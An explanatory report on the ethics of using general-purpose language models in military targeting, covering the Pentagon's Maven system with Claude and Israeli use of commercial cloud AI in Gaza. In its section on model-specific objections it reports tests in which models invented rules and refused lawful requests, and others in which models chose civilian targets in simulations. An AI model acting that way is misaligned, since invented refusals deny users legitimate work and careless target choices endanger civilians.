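# Ethical Objections to Using General-Purpose AI Models in Lethal Targeting

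## What the objections are about

Armed forces have begun to use commercial AI models, of the kind companies sell for chat, search and coding, to help choose what and whom to attack. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 reportedly relied on Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have safeguards in place. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepts that commanders may use such tools so long as people make the legal judgments,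 and allows that careful use might spare civilians.

People who argue about "military AI" are often talking about different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that armies use or may soon use, from maintenance software to drone swarms, and shows that an objection to one often fails when applied to another. Judging the objections to general-purpose models therefore requires knowing what kind of system these models are.

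### How a general-purpose model is made

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes foundation models as general-purpose AI that can do a range of tasks, such as producing text, images or audio. A language model is a foundation model that produces text, and developers build it in two main stages.

In the first, called pre-training, developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and break it into short fragments called tokens. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts all the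 numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts, translation and a good deal of reasoning from this one task, because all of them help with prediction.

After pre-training, a model only continues text. If asked a question, it may produce five more questions, as a web page might. The second stage turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations. Then people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer these judges prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that a computer can check. Nobody can check a statement about a particular building in a war zone this way. The model can still produce one, in the same even tone as its other answers, and sometimes the statement will be made up.

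By contrast, some detectors are built only to find vehicles in aerial images. Engineers gather pictures, draw a box round each vehicle, and train a network to reproduce the boxes. The detector outputs boxes, each with a label and a score. It can miss a lorry or mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but it cannot generate an account of who owns the lorry, what it is carrying or why it is there. Testing is also fairly direct, because engineers can run the detector on new pictures and count the misses and false alarms.

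None of this makes narrow systems safe. The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, has a target recogniser that learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and the people inside. But they can at least say what the training material had to cover. It is much harder to say what would count as enough training material for a model that may have to both translate phone calls and draft legal memoranda.

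### The kill chain, with an invented target

The kill chain is the path from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. American airmen usually divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the same vocabulary for what it calls dynamic targeting.

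The whole chain can take about an hour. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a residential district. At 2:48 commanders diverted a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December.

Suppose an army suspects that an armed group assembles rockets in a disused flour mill at the edge of a town. The case is hypothetical, but the tasks in it are of kinds that armies already give to software or that vendors advertise software for.

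In the "find" stage, a language model translates four thousand intercepted phone calls and flags one in which a man says that "the tubes" will be at the mill by Thursday. A vehicle detector marks two lorries in the mill's yard.

In the fix stage, analysts need the mill's exact location and some idea of what goes on there. The model searches months of reports, summarises every mention of the mill, and checks its address against a list of protected sites such as clinics and schools.

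*Track.* Cameras do most of the tracking. A language model could keep the written log and flag changes in it, for example that a family has been sleeping in the outbuilding since Sunday.

*Target.* The model could do the most at this stage. It could write the nomination, the formal proposal to approve the mill for attack. It could also rank the mill against sixty other candidates, suggest a munition, and draft the paragraph explaining why the strike would be lawful. An officer then approves or refuses the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) mentions a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a target, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war.

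*Engage.* An aircraft releases the bomb. A language model has little to do here.

In the *assess* step, the model summarizes the damage reports and local posts to describe what the bomb hit and whom it killed. That summary may go into the file for the next target.

Suppose further that "tubes" usually means irrigation pipe in the local dialect, and that the model translated it as "launch tubes". The summary repeats the phrase, the nomination cites the summary, and the legal draft cites the nomination. When the officer opens the file, launch tubes appear in four documents and look like four pieces of evidence, though all four rely on one phone call. The ICRC warns more generally that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can cascade through the rest. Using a single model at every step adds another problem, because a cross-check by the model that made the mistake is hardly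 independent.

Wood and colleagues regard software that nominates targets as more fraught than software that processes intelligence, because nomination lets people hand over the weightiest decision. They are right about the weight of that decision, but they also note that both kinds of software can make exactly the same mistakes. The damage at the mill came from the translation, which seemed to be the most minor task in the chain.

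### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The model in this story is what the literature calls decision support, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a weapon need not contain AI at all (some people count landmines) and that it works only at the moment of attack, whereas decision support can be used at almost any stage of targeting, including when someone first decides what kind of target to look for.

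The two also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. How much this protects civilians depends on whether the person can tell a bad output from a good one and has time to try. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, contend that in the American and Israeli cases human approval has formally existed, but the surrounding institutions made real control improbable.

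Changing a setting can also move a system from one category to the other. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the selected target itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends as much on configuration and orders as on the machine. General-purpose models are almost entirely decision-support systems, so the long debate over "killer robots" applies to them mainly where human approval has become a formality.

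### What an attacker owes

The law of war places three duties on those who plan or decide on attacks. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps they must take to verify the target and spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that this law covers AI like every other means of warfare. The duties fall on people, not software, so an officer who relies on software can still break the law.

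For the mill, distinction depends on whether the group assembles rockets there, and proportionality on the expected harm to the family in the outbuilding, among others. Precautions would include having someone who knows the dialect listen to the recording. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military. The United States and Israel have not ratified that treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway. Wolf also argues that the duty applies well before an operator sees a target on a screen, including when an army decides which classes of people count as targets, how to sort people into those classes, and which features to sort by. On this view, the decision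 to use a language model at all requires care.

The law rests on a moral idea that philosophers call liability. A person is *liable* to be killed when killing them does not wrong them. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer holds that combatants lose their right to life simply by fighting, while Jeff McMahan and others hold that people become liable by being responsible for a wrongful threat. On either view, liability depends on facts about the particular person, which the killer can easily get wrong. So whoever kills needs good reason to believe that the target is liable, and must take due care in forming that belief.

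Philosophers disagree about how certain a soldier must be before killing someone. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that a soldier may never intentionally kill someone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty rises with the seriousness of a mistake. For a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque nearly always requires conclusive reason for that belief. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk it takes to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the threshold should be the preponderance of the evidence, which roughly means "more likely than not". Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt and examines whether moral theory could use decision theory, which weighs possible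 outcomes by their probability. Elsewhere, Lazar defends the view that a killing is worse in itself the more likely it was, given the evidence, that the victim was not liable to be killed.

The choice between preponderance and conclusive reason affects whether an army may act on a system's nominations. Suppose a system nominates people as members of an armed group and is right nine times in ten. Each nomination, taken alone, passes the test of preponderance but falls well short of conclusive reason. An army that acted on a hundred of them without further checks should expect to kill ten people who did not belong to the group.

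A justified belief can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a police officer who kills a prankster pretending to be a suicide bomber. The officer is not to blame, and the justified belief makes the killing less wrong, but the killing still seems objectively wrong. Excuses of this sort depend on how the belief came about. An officer who reads in a language model's output that the mill holds launch tubes has good reason to believe it only if there is good reason to think the model is usually right about this sort of material, or if someone has checked.

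### Which objections are specific to these models

Many of the common objections apply to any military AI. Human Rights Watch mainly objects that armies field systems faster than they can test them, that the speed of AI-assisted attacks leaves too little time for precautions, and that operators defer to the machine. Blanchard and Bruun add opacity, poor battlefield data, enemy tampering, and failure in conditions the system wasn't designed for. All of these objections can apply to a vehicle detector or to Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated residents of Gaza by their likely membership of armed groups. Khlaaf and colleagues say Lavender is not a foundation model. The lessons from Lavender about haste and deference still apply to chat models, but its error rate can't be used to estimate theirs.

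Other objections arise from the nature of general-purpose models. One is that a language model can give reasons for its mistakes, whereas a detector's mistake is just a box in the wrong place. Küsters and Conradie observe that an untrained operator will struggle to tell a reliable recommendation from a plausible fabrication. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions built on military doctrine, found models more reliable at picking out facts in a scenario than at justifying a course of action. When asked for a justification, some invented rules and others refused lawful requests. These findings bear directly on the legal paragraph in the mill's file. The paper calls it premature to use such models for military decision support without extra controls.

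Breadth also makes general-purpose models hard to test. Engineers in safety-critical fields test a system against a claim narrow enough to be proved false, such as "finds lorries in daylight from this height and misses fewer than one in twenty". "Helps analysts" is too vague to test this way. Training also leaves general models with tendencies that no army asked for. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models selected civilian and dual-use targets in simulated conflicts.

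Other objections concern the models' commercial origin. Khlaaf and colleagues object that these models were trained on personal data about civilians, which could help compile target lists, and that an enemy can probe a publicly available model for weaknesses before encountering the military version. A commercial model's owner may also want a say in its use, whereas missile makers seldom set conditions on whom their customers may target.

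An army could answer several of these points by restricting the model. It might allow only translation and search, require a link to the original recording, and leave target nomination and legal drafting to people. ARMOR 2025 recommends a separate checking system that passes doubtful cases to a human. This seems a good partial reply, but the more an army restricts the model, the less reason it has to use a general-purpose one. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) remarks that many of the proposed uses are really jobs for machine learning in general, and Khlaaf and colleagues hold that models built for one military purpose do that job better. Translation and summarising long documents are the obvious exceptions.

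### Two standards

We can judge a model's fitness for a given step by an absolute standard, whether it is good enough for the task, or by a comparative one, whether it is better than what it replaces.

Human Rights Watch applies the absolute standard. Its briefing argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate a system's effects cannot meet their legal duties while using it, even if no civilian dies. How good the output must be depends on the task. A translation needs to be much more accurate if it goes straight into a target nomination than if a linguist will check it first.

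Defenders of military AI usually argue that it should be judged against human performance, and they have a point, since tired analysts also mistranslate phone calls. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises their case as faster processing, fewer human errors and less civilian harm, and says that this is in tension with reports from Gaza. Küsters and Conradie say more bluntly that there is no evidence of any such reduction.

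A model can meet one standard and fail the other. It might outperform an exhausted night shift and still be too unreliable to justify killing anyone. It might also be reliable enough when judged alone but worse than an available linguist, in which case the duty to take feasible precautions is a reason to use the linguist.

Comparisons also need a fixed unit. Suppose that analysts nominate a hundred targets a month and get ten wrong, and that a model halves the error rate but raises the number of nominations to five hundred. Each nomination is now more likely to be right, but twenty-five are wrong instead of ten. Whether that is better depends on what would have happened to the four hundred additional places without the model. An army would have struck some of them anyway, on worse evidence, and left others alone.

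## How a language model works inside the Pentagon's Maven system

Maven is the best-documented case of a commercial language model being used close to decisions about what to attack. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, which specialises in combining data, took its place. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper draws on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, officials' speeches, and *Project Maven*, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

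### From data feed to strike

Maven starts by merging many data feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 of them in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. They include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records and the state of supplies. These feeds used to arrive in incompatible formats on separate terminals, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software could merge such feeds long before language models existed.

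Image detectors then search the pictures. When one finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears round the target on the analyst's screen, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The detectors are narrow systems, like the vehicle detector in the previous section. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, a defence-market analysis, states that Claude does not do this detection work in Maven.

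Maven shows the detections on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians in the area. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator clicks on a detected target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. An algorithm ranks the options. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance. None of this needs a language model either. Ordinary software can sort aircraft by flight time and fuel, and an engineer can check the result.

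The operator then picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

In a demonstration, approval looks like one more click, but the ordinary American process involves many more people. Forecast International, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes an intelligence staff that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches munitions to targets. A lawyer advises the commander, who decides, and other staffs turn the decisions into a war plan and then into orders for aircraft. Maven compresses some of these stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that commanders keep the final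 decision, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. But a commander can formally make that decision after studying a target for an hour or glancing at it for a few seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, finds that the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear.

RUSI says Maven offers AI tools for estimating civilian harm before a strike and assessing damage afterward. Programs for calculating blast effects existed before language models. A language model could combine those programs' results with incoming reports in a written assessment, but no public source establishes that Maven's does.

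### What the language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. Palantir has not published the details, but similar systems usually work as follows. An analyst types a question. The software searches the connected data for relevant records and adds them as text to the model's input, alongside the question. The model produces either an answer or a request in a fixed format, such as a search for every radar detection within ten kilometres of a bridge. Another program runs the search and returns the results as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. Engineers call a model that works this way an agent.

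CSIS names several tools built on this layer. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another tool includes a policy library that runs on a language model. It helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a clerical task in which a mistake would seldom kill anyone.

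The more consequential uses are closer to planning. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action, and starts carrying out parts of the plan from the same window. The video showed features Palantir planned to build, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of current practice. In March 2026, however, Palantir described feeding detections from drone sensors to an agent, which recommended next steps.

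"Course of action" therefore covers two different kinds of output. A ranked list of aircraft is calculated from known inputs. When an assistant proposes what to do about a column of vehicles, its answer may depend on what the vehicles are, where they are going and why, and the model can fabricate any of these. The model may also receive only the detector's labels, without the image. In the flour mill example, the two lorries might reach the model as two lines of text. If one was really a bus, the model could not detect the error without the image, and its summary would repeat it.

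Forecast International thinks Claude served mainly as an organising layer over Maven's other parts, and that Maven could run without it, though operators would have to do more by hand. It concedes that its picture of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. If that picture is right, the Pentagon could remove the language model and still have a targeting system, so someone can object to the model without objecting to Maven as a whole. Anyone weighing objections to the model would then count only the benefit it adds, which is much less than everything Maven does.

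### The evidence on speed and staffing

An assessment that CSIS quotes found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, could match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 20-person figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the corps held in 2023 and 2024. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* attributes the figure to a study by Georgetown University.

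A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable even if the comparison is rough. But the corps achieved it in exercises, where nobody shoots back and a wrong target kills no one. The smaller team may also have made more mistakes, even though it matched the earlier cell's performance. Claude contributed little or nothing to the reduction, since the Pentagon only began to integrate it into Maven in late 2024. The result is evidence that merged data, image detectors and a common map reduce the staff needed.

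The evidence that language models themselves speed up targeting is much thinner. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that they make it five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Project Maven's budget is secret and the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book.

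Even if the official is right, a gain this large affects how people check the work. Suppose a nomination used to take ten hours, including one hour for an officer to check it. If software did the other nine hours' work instantly, the job would still take an hour, a tenfold gain. If the two gains in the official's claim multiply to fifty, the job takes twelve minutes, including the check. An army could keep the full hour by hiring more checkers to work in parallel, but it would give up some of the saving in staff.

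The figure that drew the most attention is the number of targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours from 28 February 2026, which was more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but does not name the earlier campaign it is comparing against. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate.

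Neither number measures how fast Maven finds targets. Militaries prepare the opening strikes of an air campaign in advance, and the Post reported that Maven suggested targets while planning was still under way. The count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles the United States had in range. It shows that the American targeting system could supply approved targets as fast as the forces could strike them, but not how many of the thousand the United States would have struck without a language model, or how many were mistakes.

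### What Claude did in Iran and Venezuela

Officials and companies have confirmed on the record that Claude was part of the system. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through AIP. In March 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. That month Stanley discussed how long it would take to replace the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

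Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, reported that during planning for a strike on Iran, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance. One of the two people said the AI tools also evaluate strikes afterwards. The New York Times (2026), in an article of 11 March on the strike that hit a school in Minab, stated that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times gave no source for that statement, and the officials it interviewed for the article were anonymous.

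The Post and Times accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the Post's sentence, Maven suggests the targets, and "powered by Claude" could mean anything from choosing them to tidying up the wording. The coordinates could have come straight from a database or a detector. A "point of interest" becomes a target once an officer nominates it, so a model that picks out points of interest has considerable influence over the target list. Forecast International sides with the Times, saying that Claude's work feeds into target generation but does not itself recommend targets. Scientific American describes Claude as summarising information for the Pentagon and notes that it "can't pull a trigger", which is true but doesn't settle whether it helps choose targets.

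*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but they were describing the whole platform rather than Claude's part in it. The public evidence supports, at most, that Maven produced ranked suggestions and that Claude helped process the material behind them. No one outside the government and its contractors knows whether Claude ever proposed a target or set its rank. Even the lesser role that the Times describes could allow a mistake like the mistranslation at the flour mill.

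Claude's role in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in January 2026 is even less clear. The Post reported that US forces used Claude in the raid. CSIS cites press reports that they used it through an unspecified Palantir system, while Lawfare mentions reports that Maven's software supported the operation. A raid to seize one man requires maps, schedules and intelligence summaries, and a language model might have handled any of these without helping to choose a target.

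### A change of models

The Pentagon had by then fallen out with Anthropic over the limits the company set on Claude's use. In early March 2026 it formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Stanley said even starting the switch would take more than a month. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, explained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

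On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports Michael's claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But sources told the BBC later that month that Claude was still in Maven. Perhaps the new models had become the standard choice while some older tools still used Claude, but nobody has confirmed this. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but was also defending a decision to expel a supplier that was suing the department.

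Users' preferences and response times are weak grounds for trusting a model with targeting. People may like a model because it is accurate, or because it writes clearly and agrees with them. The timing also raises doubts. If Maven switched models after the June tests, the new ones had at most a few weeks between testing and operational use. It may have switched earlier, while tests continued on other systems.

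Palantir advertises its software as "model-agnostic", meaning that customers can swap one language model for another. The connections may carry over, but operators would have to learn the new model's weaknesses because, as Scientific American points out, each model fails in its own ways. An analyst who has learned over several months that Claude tends to garble a certain kind of place name would not know how Grok handles it. Any tests of Claude in Maven would also have to be repeated for each successor and each new version.

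Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, said at a conference that Harper covered that it had over 100,000 by 22 September. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units its order covers. Most of these people are probably not choosing targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The growth in accounts therefore does not measure how many more people use it to plan strikes.

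The Pentagon has become less open about the office that runs Maven. This autumn it renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI, and removed most officials' names from the office's website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, asked in late November who directs the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director had been reported in August, no longer held the post. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who did.

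## Commercial cloud and language models in Israeli military intelligence during the Gaza war

In Maven, Claude worked inside the targeting platform, whereas the commercial AI that Israel used during the war in Gaza supported the intelligence work that comes before anyone nominates a target. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and of the OpenAI models sold through it. Meanwhile, the military's own software was nominating people and buildings for attack. Public debate often treats these systems as a single "AI targeting machine", which makes it hard to tell what the commercial models contributed.

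### Lavender, Azure and Unit 8200's own model

The Israeli military built Lavender itself, to rate how likely a person is to be a militant. In an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, an intelligence officer who had used Lavender said its scores run from 0 to 100 and draw on intelligence such as family ties and intercepted phone calls. The Gospel, which the military launched in early 2021, suggests buildings to strike. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) also describes "Where's Daddy?", a program that reportedly told operators when someone Lavender had flagged came home. None of these accounts describes a commercial language model doing the scoring.

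Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans, 37,000 at one point, with little human oversight. The article's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They did this despite knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

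One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant, but would miss a man with no link to any armed group. The 10 per cent figure also depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

The military disputes this picture. It told +972 and Local Call that such systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions. GZERO Media reports that the military, in a statement to CNN, did not deny that Lavender exists but said it was not using AI to identify terrorists. The following February it told AP that analysts do use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and then examine those targets independently with high-ranking officers. The military may be distinguishing between helping to identify a target and identifying one. The Lavender sources were anonymous, and their account may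 not fit later practice because they were describing the first weeks of the war.

Azure is Microsoft's cloud, which rents out storage, computing power and ready-made AI services to customers of all kinds. According to AP, Israel's defence ministry signed a three-year, $133 million contract with Microsoft in 2021, and its agreements covered at least 635 subscriptions, some under the names of particular units. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. A UN report quoted in Windows Central's *A UN Human Rights Council report lists Microsoft among big tech companies* describes Nimbus as largely funded by the defence ministry. Much less is known about what the military did with Nimbus than about its use of Azure.

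Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of America's National Security Agency, has also been building its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, relies on three security sources and a public lecture by the project's lead, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit run it offline. Sayedoff also said that existing models could process only formal Arabic, not the spoken dialects. So the unit collected Arabic text, much of it from intercepted conversations, and recruited reservists from technology companies to help. One source put the collection at about 100 billion words.

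The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, so it is very unlikely to have influenced strikes in the first year of the war. The reporters could not establish whether the army had put it to use. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch raises an objection that would apply even if the model made no mistakes. He objects that the unit took the private conversations of people who were not suspected of any crime and used them to build something that might later turn people into suspects.

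### One call, from interception to target file

No outsider has followed a real call from interception to airstrike, but the reports describe most of the steps. Suppose a man in Gaza phones his cousin about money he owes for a second-hand generator.

Unit 8200 records a phone call between two cousins and stores it whether or not either man is a suspect. A few years earlier, it would probably have kept the recording only if one of them was, because its own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of people. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a second joint investigation in August 2025, traces the change to a late 2021 meeting between Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then designed a separate area of Azure where the unit could store the calls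 of millions of people. Israeli sources gave the goal as "a million calls an hour".

Software then transcribes the audio and translates it into Hebrew, and a commercial model could do both. An intelligence officer told AP that the military uses Azure to compile intercepted calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. But +972 Magazine reports that Unit 8200 also has its own smaller language models for transcription and translation, so outsiders can't tell whether a commercial or in-house model handled a given call.

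The officer explained that the Arabic word for "payment" also means the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. If the machine translates the word as "grip", an Arabic speaker who heard the recording would know from the talk of generators that this was wrong. Someone who reads only the Hebrew would see a weapon part, with no sign that the word could have meant anything else.

The officer told AP that he relies on Azure to search masses of text for terms and patterns, including people giving each other directions, and that the military's own systems can then help pinpoint locations. A search for weapon parts would return the cousins' call because "payment" was mistranslated as "launcher grip". The opposite mistake, translating a real mention of a launcher grip as a payment, would hide a militant from the same search, and probably nobody would notice.

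The error can then pass into the purpose-built systems. Staff can cross-check the Azure material against them, and Lavender's scores rest partly on intercepted calls. If the mistranslated call raises the man's score, a reader can't tell from the score that a single word was responsible. AP does not establish that Azure translations feed into Lavender automatically, but an analyst could also transfer the error by hand.

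The analyst then opens the man's profile, which shows when he called and the names and numbers of the people on the call. The analyst has to take an extra step to hear the original audio. The military says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. A careful reviewer would discard the call. If the reviewer missed the mistake, the target file could contain a conversation about weapons, a raised score and an address, and the case against the man could depend on one word, as at the flour mill.

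This mistranslation actually happened. The officer told AP that the person verifying the translation missed the error at first, and that he himself noticed it only because he happened to be there. It could have put people discussing payments on target lists. The safeguard the military describes was in place but nearly failed. The officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations. AP doesn't say whether the translator was a commercial product.

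He described another near miss, in which the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students. A language model may not have been involved in that case.

Commanders in the West Bank may choose whom to arrest without involving an Arabic speaker. According to +972 Magazine, they can read raw intelligence in Hebrew and pick suspects from it without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. One source said that sometimes a commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month". Machine translation speeds up the process in such cases, but it removes a person who could understand the original.

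### What the usage figures show

The Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack, according to AP. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes). AP's figures come from internal company data and documents. Its reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of them anonymously.

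A growth multiple means little without the starting figure. An army that went from translating 50 documents a day to 10,000 would show the same growth as one that went from 5,000 to a million. AP found heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but its data did not show which OpenAI models. AP noted that OpenAI's speech model, Whisper, can make up text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric. Such an error would be frightening in a transcript of a suspect's call, though AP doesn't show that the military used Whisper.

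The August 2025 investigation drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggest that by July 2025 the military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were phone calls, that would be roughly 36 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. But the military also stores other kinds of data, and the documents do not show how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

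The claim most relevant to targeting, that Unit 8200 used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, has a narrower basis in the accounts three intelligence sources gave the reporters. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Both claims may be true, since an archive of everyone's calls could reveal real plots and also supply false leads.

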